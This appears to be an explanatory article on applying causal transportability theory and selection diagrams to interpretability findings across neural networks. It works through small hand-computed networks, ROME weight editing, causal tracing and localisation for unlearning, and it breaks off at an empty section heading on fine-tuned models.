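# What selection nodes represent when the source and the target are two trained neural networks

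## Selection diagrams, and a neural network written as a causal model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical functions, usually arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers in those functions that training on data adjusts, and its activations are the intermediate results it computes on a given input. To show that one part of a network causes a behaviour, researchers change that part's activations while the network runs and observe how the output changes. Each experiment concerns one network, but researchers usually care about others too, such as the next release of the same model, a larger version, or a model from another company.

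Whether such findings carry over is an open question. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports a test of transferring tools that act on activations between 11 language models from five families, covering all 110 ordered pairs. Earlier work had found that directions mapped from one model family to another often change behaviour no more than random directions do. In the new test, much of the failure came from the data used to fit the map between two models. Adding unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool operates on brought recovery to between 88% and 102%. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) raises the wider question of which aspects of a claim about one model's mechanisms should hold in other models, and on what principles.

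Statisticians face a very similar problem when they decide whether a trial in one city supports a conclusion about another. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a formal theory of this problem for human populations in the early 2010s. Its main tool is the selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes that mark where two populations may differ.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

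Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, build the theory on structural causal models. A model of this type consists of:

- a set $U$ of outside inputs, whose causes lie beyond the model;
- a set $V = \{V_1, \dots, V_n\}$ of variables inside the model;
- for each $V_i$, a function $f_i$ that computes its value from its direct causes and its outside input $U_i$;
- a probability distribution $P(u)$ over the outside inputs.

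Each function $f_i$ is a mechanism. An arrow into every variable from each of its direct causes gives the model's causal graph.

Their running example concerns a medical treatment. Let $Z$ be a person's age, $X$ the treatment and $Y$ the outcome. In a stripped-down version,

$$z = f_Z(u_Z), \qquad x = f_X(z, u_X), \qquad y = f_Y(x, z, u_Y).$$

Older people seek treatment more often, and age also affects the outcome directly, so comparing treated and untreated people in passive data mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of age. An experimenter avoids this by assigning the treatment, and the do-operator represents that assignment mathematically. The operation $do(x_0)$ replaces the function $f_X$ with $x = x_0$ and leaves every other function unchanged. The causal effect $P(y \mid do(x_0))$ is the distribution of $Y$ in the altered model.

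The last step, leaving every other function alone, requires mechanisms to be separate parts, so that one can change while the rest stay fixed. The idea that two populations differ in one mechanism and share the others also depends on this separation.

### Selection nodes and transport

In a transportability problem, researchers can run experiments in a source population but can only observe a target population. A causal effect is transportable if the source experiments, together with passive observations of both populations, determine its value in the target.

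To decide this, Pearl and Bareinboim draw one causal graph for both populations. They add a selection node $S_i$ with an arrow into $V_i$ whenever they suspect that $f_i$ differs from its counterpart $f_i^*$ in the target, or that $P(U_i)$ differs from $P^*(U_i)$. Leaving out a node assumes that the mechanism is the same in both populations, whereas adding one assumes nothing. Every conclusion about the target that draws on the source depends on such assumptions of sameness. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, compare a missing selection node to a missing arrow in an ordinary causal graph, which also represents an assumption.

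Suppose a randomised trial in Los Angeles has measured the effect of the treatment in every age group, and somebody wants the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only difference, the diagram has a single selection node, pointing at $Z$, and the effect in New York is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

The first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from New York's age statistics. Suppose 10% of treated young people and 30% of treated old people recover. If Los Angeles is 70% young and New York is 40% young, the overall recovery rate among treated people is 16% in the trial and a predicted 22% in New York.

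This reweighting is correct only because no selection node points at $Y$ and because $Z$ is age. Suppose instead that $Z$ is language proficiency, which is correlated with age but affects neither treatment nor outcome, and that nobody has measured age. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers just acquire the skill younger, the Los Angeles result holds in New York unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. Yet the observed distributions can be identical to those in the case where $Z$ is age. If $Z$ is instead a biological marker through which the treatment affects the disease, and the cities differ in how the marker responds to treatment, the weights become $P^*(z \mid x)$. Choosing the right formula therefore requires knowing where in the causal diagram the cities differ, which the statistics alone never determine.

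The general test is Pearl and Bareinboim's Theorem 1. It treats the choice of population as one more variable and writes the effect in the target as $P(y \mid do(x), s)$. It then uses the do-calculus, a set of three rules that permit an analyst to drop an observation, to exchange an intervention for an observation, or to drop an intervention, each under a condition on the graph. The effect is transportable if these rules can turn the expression into one where $S$ appears only in terms that contain no do-operator. The reason is simple. Terms without $S$ are the same in both populations, so the source experiments supply them; terms without a do-operator need only passive observation of the target. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, describes the aim as separating the do-operator from $S$. In the age example the steps are

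$$P(y \mid do(x), s) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z, s)\, P(z \mid do(x), s) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P(z \mid s).$$

We can drop $s$ from the first factor because the city has no further effect on the outcome once age and treatment are fixed. We can drop $do(x)$ from the second because treatment does not change age. For effects of the form $P^*(y \mid do(x))$, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and Bareinboim and Pearl give an algorithm that finds a transport formula whenever one exists.

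A selection node that points only at $X$ is harmless, since the intervention deletes $f_X$ anyway. An analyst who has no reason to think that the populations share any mechanism puts a node on every variable. Nothing then carries over from the source, and the analyst can learn about the target only by observing it. By definition, a function that differs slightly between the populations gets the same node as one that differs completely. This matters a great deal for neural networks, because separately trained networks typically differ at least a little in every component.

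All of this requires that the two populations share one causal diagram. Bareinboim and Pearl state the condition plainly: corresponding equations must have the same arguments, while the form of each function may vary arbitrarily. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) spells it out as the same variables, the same graph, the same meaning for each intervention, and differences only at a known set of variables. (Pearl and Bareinboim allow some relaxation of the shared graph.)

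### A feed-forward network as a causal model

A feed-forward network, in which information passes from input to output without loops, fits this scheme with very little translation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, sum up the correspondence in a section heading: "the compute graph is the causal graph". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls the framing standard in the field. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a small example, the chain

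$$X \to H_1 \to H_2 \to Y,$$

in which each variable after $X$ has its own function, and that function takes only the variable just before it.

$X$ is the only outside input, which for a language model is the prompt. $H_1$ and $H_2$ are layers of activations, $Y$ is the output, and the mechanisms are the functions that the trained weights define. Most language models are transformers, whose graphs are much denser. Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input, so the graph has an arrow from each component to every component in later layers.

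Interventions on a network are do-operations in the literal sense. Setting an activation to zero replaces its function with a constant. Patching replaces an activation with a chosen value or with one taken from another run. Suppose a model completes one prompt about the capital of France and another about the capital of Italy. A researcher runs the Italian prompt, copies in one component's activation from the French run, and checks how far the model's preference moves from "Rome" to "Paris". If $g$ measures that preference, Asiaee's normalised score for the patch is

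$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patch}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1, where the clean run is the French one and the corrupted run the Italian one. A score of 1 means that the patch restored the preference in full. The reported finding is the average of $\Delta$ over a distribution of prompts and a distribution of interventions, and this average is the thing to transport. Asiaee stresses that both distributions are part of the claim. In tests that swap a random subset of a simplified model's variables, swapping each with probability 0.1 and swapping each with probability 0.5 measure different quantities, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

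In such a model, a selection node on an internal component can mean only that the component's function differs between source and target. The clause about $P(U_i)$ doesn't apply there, because internal components have no outside inputs of their own. Outside inputs can differ only at the prompt. If the weights are the same and only the mix of prompts has changed, the New York formula applies, with prompt type in place of age. We measure the average effect for each type, then reweight by how common each type is in the target. The warning about language proficiency also applies. Prompt length, for example, may be a proxy for some other property that determines the effect, in which case the effects measured for each length need not hold on the new prompts.

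A selection node on a component that the experimenter never touched can still overturn the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a toy network that shows this well. Two internal nodes copy a binary input, $A := X$ and $B := X$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Ablating $A$ (holding it at 0) changes nothing, because $B$ still carries the input through. Now take a target network in which $B$ is stuck at 0 and everything else is the same. On ordinary inputs its output is identical to the source's. Ablating $A$, however, now forces the output to 0 every time. The selection node sits on $B$, and the transport formula handles it correctly with $B$ in the role of age:

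$$P^*(y \mid do(A{=}0)) = \sum_b P(y \mid do(A{=}0), b)\, P^*(b).$$

Recordings from the target show that $B$ is always 0 there, and the source experiment shows that the output is 0 whenever $A$ and $B$ are both 0. Together these give the correct prediction of the effect, which someone who recorded only the target's outputs would have missed.

McGrath and colleagues found a compensating effect of this sort in a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and layer 20 made up for part of its lost contribution to the output. In the causal model, the ablation changes only the mechanism for layer 18. Layer 20 computes the same function as before on a different input. The compensation is therefore part of the ablation's effect, and it will carry over to another network only if the later layers there respond in the same way.

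Patching also complicates the rule that a node on $X$ is harmless. The rule holds when the experimenter sets $X$ to the same fixed value in both networks. In practice, the patched value often comes from the component's own function in another run of the network under study, so if that function differs in the target, the patch does too. Running "the same experiment" in a second network can thus mean inserting the same numbers, or inserting whatever the second network computes on the same donor prompt. These are different interventions, and one can ignore a node on the patched component only when the numbers are the same.

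Networks have one large advantage over cities. Nobody can write down the function by which age affects recovery in New York, so leaving out a selection node there is a judgement from background knowledge. A network with public weights comes with all its functions written out, so anyone can check whether a component has the same weights in both networks. Within the same architecture, components with equal weights compute the same function, though components with different weights may do so too. Anyone with the target's weights can also repeat the experiment on it. Transport formulas then matter mainly when the target's internals are inaccessible, when repeating the experiment would take too many resources, or when the claim is meant to cover networks that nobody has trained yet.

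### What determinism changes

A structural causal model is deterministic once its outside inputs are fixed, and a neural network has unusually few such inputs. In the medical example, every variable has its own source of variation, so two people of the same age may make different choices about treatment. In a network, the prompt and the intervention determine everything else. (A language model that picks its words at random does so after computing their probabilities.) All the randomness in a reported average comes from drawing prompts and, where the experimenter samples them, interventions.

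One consequence is that one can learn much less from passive observation than one would expect from the do-calculus. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, point out that the standard methods for computing causal effects from observational data assume positivity, meaning that certain combinations of values occur with non-zero probability. Variables that are fully determined by their causes can violate this assumption. For discrete variables, they prove that most effects cannot be computed from passive data without some positivity constraint. In one case they discuss, a variable $Z$ affects both $X$ and $Y$, and one would normally compute the effect of $X$ on $Y$ by comparing different values of $X$ at the same $Z$. In a transformer, let $Z$ be the residual stream entering a layer, $X$ the layer's output, and $Y$ the final output, which depends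 on both. Only one value of $X$ ever occurs for a given $Z$, so this comparison is impossible however many prompts one records.

"Trivial" transport, which computes the effect from observations of the target alone, is therefore mostly unavailable unless the analyst also uses the target's weights. Chen and Darwiche show that knowing some variables are deterministic, even without knowing their functions, makes certain otherwise uncomputable effects computable and lets some variables go unmeasured. An interpretability researcher who has the weights also knows the functions.

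Interventions can also push a network into states that no prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ in two dimensions. A patched activation that combines the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point lies at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. Given enough patches, the same happens for nearly any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common intervention methods, and in each case the distance between altered and natural activations exceeded the natural variation.

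Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid. Some of the drift is harmless because it occurs in directions that do not affect later layers. In other cases, the unusual activation switches on pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and the output may even appear to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

Two mechanisms $f_i$ and $f_i^*$ may agree on every activation that ordinary prompts produce and disagree outside that range. Passively recording activations on those prompts would never reveal the difference, but a patch that lands outside the range would have different effects in the two networks. This problem for transport is rarely so sharp in trials on people. By definition, the selection diagram needs a selection node here because the functions differ. An analyst who assumes the mechanisms are the same because their activations match on ordinary prompts would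 leave it out.

### Transportability in interpretability research

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explicitly bring the theory into interpretability. They argue that interpretability claims should name the causal quantity they are about and the evidence that supports it. In their account, an intervention on activations supports a claim about the average change in behaviour over the prompts tested. If overwriting a layer's representation makes a model refuse requests, that supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new ways of tricking the model. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This distinction is basic to transport because the theory moves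 the effects of stated interventions from one population to another and has no rule for moving a claim that some component "is" the mechanism.

Joshi and colleagues give an example of a transportability problem. Suppose researchers have found a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, that makes GPT-4 more honest on some set of prompts. Does it work on other types of prompt, on other models, or in conditions of use that nobody saw during development? Joshi and colleagues note that causal inference has tools for such questions, "tools that interpretability research has largely not yet adopted". They also suggest that unexamined transportability assumptions lead to failures of model editing, in which researchers change a stored fact by altering weights but the old answer returns when someone rephrases the question. They list as an open research question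 whether the formal criteria could predict, before an edit, which prompts it will generalise to.

The GPT-4 example combines two problems, moving the vector to other prompts and moving it to another model, and the second is much harder. Moving the vector to other prompts keeps every mechanism fixed, so the diagram has one selection node, at the prompt. The remaining task is to find out which properties of prompts govern the effect and how common they are in the new setting. Moving the vector to another model may require selection nodes on every component. The vector is also a list of numbers in GPT-4's own axes, so it doesn't fit a model with a different number of activations per layer. Before placing any nodes, someone has to decide which activations in the two models count as the same variable, or describe both models by a simpler causal model that each of them matches, as work on causal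 abstraction does.

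## Small networks worked by hand, and one real network with an edited layer

A network with two internal units is small enough to work through by hand, and it shows most of what can go wrong when someone draws a selection diagram for two networks. Let the inputs be $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_2, \qquad y = 2h_1 + h_2.$$

The output is 3 on the input $(1,1)$. Setting $h_1$ to 0 lowers the output to 1, and setting $h_1$ to 2 raises it to 5. Suppose a researcher has these two experimental results and wants to know whether they hold in four other networks.

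| Network | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | Output on $(1,1)$ | After $do(h_1{=}0)$ | After $do(h_1{=}2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $2h_1+h_2$ | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Doubled | $2x_1$ | $x_2$ | $2h_1+h_2$ | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Reweighted | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $3h_1+h_2$ | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Swapped | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | $h_1+2h_2$ | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Rotated | $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ | $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ | $(3h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ | 3 | 0 | about 4.2 |

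### Four targets for one source

The doubled network needs one selection node, on $h_1$. Both experimental results hold there, because the intervention deletes the only function that differs. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect directly transportable when it has the same value in both populations. However, interpretability researchers usually report how far an ablation moves the output from its normal value, and that drop is 2 in the source and 4 in the doubled network. The ablated output of 1 carries over from the source experiment, and an ordinary run of the target gives the baseline of 5, so the drop of 4 is still easy to predict by subtraction.

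In the reweighted network, the selection node points at $y$. Setting $h_1$ to 2 gives 7 in this network and 5 in the source, so the source's result doesn't transfer. Setting $h_1$ to 0 gives 1 in both networks because the changed weight is multiplied by zero. A researcher who tested only zero-ablation would see the networks agree and could easily conclude that the mechanism is the same.

Passive recordings of the target can supply the 7, although the source experiment can't. An ordinary run on the input $(2,1)$ gives $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 1$ and an output of 7. This is "trivial" transport, and it works here because $x_1$ affects $y$ only through $h_1$. It is mostly unavailable in transformers.

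The swapped network computes exactly the same function as the source, $2x_1 + x_2$. Unit for unit, every mechanism differs, and setting $h_1$ to 0 gives 2. (If the diagram has just one arrow into each unit, the two networks don't even share a diagram, since $h_1$ depends on a different input in each. Drawing arrows from both inputs to both units, with some weights at zero, restores a common diagram with three selection nodes.)

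The rotated network also computes $2x_1 + x_2$, but no single unit carries $x_1$. On the input $(1,1)$, $h_1$ is $\sqrt2$ and $h_2$ is 0. Zeroing $h_1$ changes the output from 3 to 0 and zeroing $h_2$ leaves it at 3, so neither reproduces the source's ablated output of 1.

### The alignment map

The differences in the last two networks disappear under a better matching of variables. For the swapped network, pair the source's $h_1$ with the target's $h_2$ and vice versa. All three mechanisms then agree and the diagram has no selection nodes. For the rotated network, define two new variables from the target's activations:

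$$a = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Simplifying gives $a = x_1$, $b = x_2$ and $y = 2a + b$, which are the source's equations. To set $a$ to 0 and keep $b$ at 1, an experimenter writes $1/\sqrt2$ into $h_1$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ into $h_2$. The output is then 1, as in the source.

An alignment map specifies which activations in a network represent which variable of a causal graph. Any selection diagram for two networks presupposes an alignment map for each. For cities, this step needs no mention because age in Los Angeles and age in New York are plainly the same variable. In networks, matching units by their position in the layer is also an alignment map, but often a bad one, because networks that differ only in their random seed may have the same units in different positions.

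The location of the selection node also depends on how a variable is scaled. In the doubled network, let the variable be $a = h_1/2$ instead of $h_1$. Then $a = x_1$, as in the source, and $y = 4a + h_2$. The selection node has moved from the hidden unit to the output, although the network is unchanged. Setting $a$ to 2 gives $y = 9$, so a result that carried over under the first matching fails under the second. In the reweighted network, using $a = 1.5h_1$ moves the node the other way, from the output to the hidden unit. Rescaling can't remove the node altogether, because each network computes a different overall function from the source, so at least one of its mechanisms must differ.

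So a statement like "these two networks differ only in layer 5" is incomplete without an alignment map, and more than one map usually fits the data. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations into new variables and then reconstructs the activations from them. Applying any invertible transformation to those variables and undoing it before reconstruction leaves the error unchanged, so the error gives no reason to prefer the variables that a person would find meaningful.

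The intervention determines how much of this ambiguity a researcher can tolerate. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right block of dimensions, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual elements. The two-unit networks show the same difference. Setting both units to 0 gives an output of 0 in all five, so the swap and the rotation don't affect that experiment. Only an experiment on one variable depends on how the two variables are divided.

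### A case with probabilities

Most findings about language models are averages over prompts, so the next example has some probability in it. A researcher overwrites one component of a model with a fixed vector, $x$, and counts how often the model then adds a warning to its answer. Let $z$ be an internal feature, a direction in the activations, that is present on prompts about medicine. With the patch in place, the warning appears on 90% of prompts where $z$ is present and on 20% of the others. The feature is present on half the prompts in the source and on 80% in the target. Weighting by $z$, just as the New York calculation weights by age, gives

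$$\text{source: } 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55, \qquad \text{target: } 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76.$$

The prediction of 0.76 rests on four assumptions:

- The alignment maps pick out the same feature $z$ in both networks.
- The patch does not itself affect $z$. If it does, the weights have to be $P^*(z \mid do(x))$, the frequency of the feature under the patch. A patch that switched the feature on for every prompt would give 0.9.
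- The components that turn the feature and the patch into an output have the same mechanisms in both networks.
- Once $z$ and the patch are fixed, nothing else that differs between source and target affects the warning.

The last of these is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose both networks receive the same prompts, and the feature is more common in the target because the function that computes it responds to milder medical wording. The feature is then present on an extra 30% of prompts, all of them mildly worded. If wording also affects the warning by a route that bypasses $z$, those prompts might produce a warning only 50% of the time. The true figure would be

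$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.64.$$

This failure follows from the selection diagram, in which two arrows point at $z$, one from the selection node and one from the wording of the prompt. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that fixing a common effect makes its otherwise independent causes dependent, which statisticians call Berkson's paradox. Among prompts where $z$ is present, the choice of network is therefore correlated with the wording, and the wording affects the output. Measuring the effect for each combination of wording and feature, then reweighting by both, corrects the problem. This matters particularly for networks because an internal feature always has causes in the prompt, and those causes usually affect the output by other routes too.

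### The site of a difference and the training factor behind it

A selection node marks where two models differ, but not why. Pearl and Bareinboim describe the nodes both as locating the mechanisms that differ and as standing for all the factors responsible, such as whatever brought older people to New York. With neural networks, it helps to separate these two meanings. The site is the variable the node points to. The training factor is whatever a developer set before or during training that made the networks differ, such as the data, the seed or the number of training steps.

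A developer who trains two models on different data knows the training factor exactly, having chosen it, but may not know the sites. Anyone with both sets of weights and an alignment map can list the sites, even without knowing the training factor.

A larger causal graph contains both:

```
architecture ──┐               ┌──> weights of h1 ──> h1
data ──────────┼── training ───┼──> weights of h2 ──> h2
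seed ──────────┘               └──> weights of y ───> y
```

Inside one trained network the weights are constants, so the usual causal graph leaves them out. Across networks they vary, and each training factor has a path to all of them. (Architecture also determines which variables exist in the first place, which an arrow into the weights doesn't capture.)

One step of training is enough to show how a single factor spreads. Write the source network with its weights visible:

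$$h_1 = w_1x_1, \qquad h_2 = w_2x_2, \qquad y = v_1h_1 + v_2h_2,$$

with $v_1 = 2$ and the other weights equal to 1. Now make a target by training on one more example, the input $(1,1)$ with a desired output of 4. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight against the derivative of the error, here $\tfrac12(y-4)^2$. Since $y - 4 = -1$, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_1} = -v_1x_1 = -2, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial w_2} = -v_2x_2 = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial v_1} = -h_1 = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial v_2} = -h_2 = -1.$$

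With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are $w_1 = 1.2$, $w_2 = 1.1$, $v_1 = 2.1$ and $v_2 = 1.1$, and the output on $(1,1)$ rises from 3 to 3.73. One extra training example has changed every mechanism, so the diagram needs three selection nodes. An example with $x_2 = 0$ would have left $w_2$ and $v_2$ unchanged, so only $h_1$ and $y$ would need nodes. Which mechanisms change therefore depends on which parts of the network are active on the new data.

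An analyst can draw this as three nodes or as one training factor with three arrows without affecting transport, because only the location of the arrows enters the analysis, as Pearl and Bareinboim remark in a footnote. A small change in training therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in the diagram, nor does the reverse hold. The doubled network could result from different data, a different seed or a manually edited weight, and the diagram for this pair of networks is the same in all three cases. The training factor matters when a claim is meant to cover networks that haven't been trained yet, because there are no weights to compare and only the factor is known.

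### A weight edit, where the editor chooses the site

If we edit a real network's weights directly, we know for certain where the edited network differs from the original. In the larger graph, the edit is a do-operation on one block of weights. It removes the arrows from training into that block and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Joshi and colleagues also count weight edits as interventions, along with changes to prompts and activations.

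*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a well-known method of this type. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The second matrix in the MLP, $W$, maps a key vector $k$ to a value vector $v = Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat the key as representing a subject and the value as representing facts about it.

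Suppose the editor wants the model to complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris". ROME does this in three steps:

1. It computes a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle by averaging the MLP's internal activations at the last token of the name, over a set of short random texts that end with the name.
2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes "Paris" likely when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the search penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject otherwise remains the same sort of thing.
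3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ maps to $v_*$, with as little disturbance as possible to other keys:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ is an estimate of how keys vary together, computed from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the value shifts by $\Lambda$ times the number $k_*^{T}C^{-1}k$, which is zero when the two keys are unrelated in the sense that $C$ defines. The edit is called "rank one" because the added matrix is a column times a row. An edit of this kind produces the reweighted network from the start of the section. If $W = (2 \;\; 1)$ holds the source's output weights, $C$ is the identity matrix, and the key $(1,0)$ must map to 3, the formula gives $\Lambda = 1$ and $\hat W = (3 \;\; 1)$.

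The selection diagram for the original and edited models has a single selection node, on the output of the edited MLP. All other weights are identical and the units are in the same places, so the correct alignment map matches units by position. On a prompt about the Space Needle, activations in later layers also change, because those layers receive a different input. Likewise, in the doubled network, $y$ goes from 3 to 5 although its mechanism is unchanged. An analyst who places selection nodes by comparing activations would put them on many layers that don't need one.

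Whether the result of an experiment done before the edit still holds therefore depends on where the experiment intervened and how much it overwrote. If it overwrote the whole residual stream with fixed numbers at every token, at some point after the edited layer, its result holds unchanged in the edited model. If it overwrote only one later component, the edited MLP still contributes to the output through the residual stream, and the analyst must account for that contribution. If it intervened before the edited layer, its effect passes through the changed matrix, and the old result is reliable only for keys that the edit barely affects.

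On real prompts the functional change is fairly narrow. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in essentially all cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before editing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy.

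### The best layer to edit and the layer where a fact seems to be

To find where the original fact was, as distinct from where the edit was made, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of patching. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then patched in individual internal states from a clean run to see which ones restored it. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the middle-layer MLPs had a large average effect at the subject's last token. ROME edits also generalised best in the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues took this agreement as support for the view that these MLPs store the facts.

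The agreement between tracing and editing disappears when the two are compared fact by fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made this comparison for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect at that layer. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

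Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the task that should favour tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance. They tested only short English prompts about simple facts, and no model larger than GPT-J.

Their suggested explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The two-unit network makes this plausible. On the input $(1,1)$, $h_1$ contributes 2 of the output's 3, so an ablation study would locate the behaviour mainly in $h_1$. An editor can raise the output to 4 either by changing $y$ to $3h_1 + h_2$ or by changing the other unit to $h_2 = 2x_2$. On $(0,1)$, however, the first edit leaves the output at 1 and the second raises it to 2. Success on the edited prompt is therefore weak evidence of where the behaviour was,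 and the choice of site mainly affects the outputs on other inputs.

Tracing also differs from editing because it sets activations in the original network, while editing sets weights and so creates a second network. The theory of transport gives no reason to think that both must work best in the same place.

More recent work mostly supports Hase and colleagues. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried every layer in three models and on five datasets to find the best one. One fixed layer per model and dataset usually did nearly as well as choosing the best layer separately for each fact. Good layers were largely the same across datasets but lay in different parts of different models, so a layer number that works in one model is a poor guide to another.

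Datta and colleagues also propose using gradients to choose layers, a method that generally beat causal tracing. The average gain in overall score on GPT-2 XL was only about 2%, though some gaps were much larger. On one dataset of biographies, edits to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 succeeded 68% of the time at the layer chosen by tracing, compared with 85% at the best fixed layer. Tracing still did better than picking layers at random, so it seems to give weak guidance about where to edit rather than none.

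Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, reached a similar view with models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The best layers to edit overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by direct measurement. Early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token were the best place to edit in both these models and comparable left-to-right ones. Single-token edits worked in both, but as the new answer grew longer, edits failed much more often in the masked models because the edit had not been optimised for the half-filled answers that arise during generation. The same intervention site can therefore be best in two networks even though the intervention's effect differs between them.

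Finer localisation may do better than whole layers. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes a method that selects individual neurons.

*Precise Localization of Memories* reports that, on a benchmark of false facts, its method had the highest edit success among methods that locate a fact before editing it. Methods based on causal tracing more often disturbed similar but unrelated facts, which fits the idea that the choice of where to edit matters most for side effects. *SCAN* (2026) likewise traces facts to components smaller than a layer, and its method beat the alternatives on almost all measures after 1,000 successive edits. A method's better score doesn't prove that its localisation step is responsible, since the methods also differ in how they write the edit.

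Some researchers still infer where a model stores knowledge from where edits work best. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports that edits to medical facts work best in layers 4–8 of three models and concludes that medical knowledge sits mainly in shallow layers. If edits can override other layers, their success in layers 4–8 doesn't show that the knowledge is mainly stored there.

In these studies, nobody knows where in the network the information is. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, controlled training so that the location would be known. They continued training two language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update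 all of them. In the two-unit network, this is like letting the extra training example change only $w_1$, which would leave one selection node instead of three.

Boglioni and colleagues then tested three methods for making a model forget some of these people, and checked whether each changed the right weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set ranks above one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the method that best suppressed the unwanted answers scored 0.515, while a simple method given the true locations scored 0.915. After further training on other people's details, the method given the locations leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses, but for phone and licence numbers the best method without them did equally well. An edit in the wrong place can therefore produce the right outputs while, at least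 sometimes, leaving the original information recoverable.

Even this design does not perfectly confine the effects of the data. Suppose the masked example has raised $w_1$ to 1.2, so the output on $(1,1)$ is 3.4. If the next example is ordinary text with a desired output of 4, the error is 0.6 instead of the 1 it would have been without the masked example, which changes the updates to all four weights. Two training runs that differ only in one masked example will therefore drift apart outside the mask too, and the pair may need more selection nodes the longer training continues.

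## A base model and its fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning means training a trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, for example to turn a general base model into a chat assistant. Of all pairs of trained networks, a base model and its fine-tuned version ought to suit a selection diagram best. They share an architecture, and the fine-tuned version starts from the base model's weights, so matching units by position usually works as an alignment map. This usually avoids the need for tools such as crosscoders, which learn one set of features for two models at once. But unlike a ROME edit, fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network.

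### A circuit for tracking boxes

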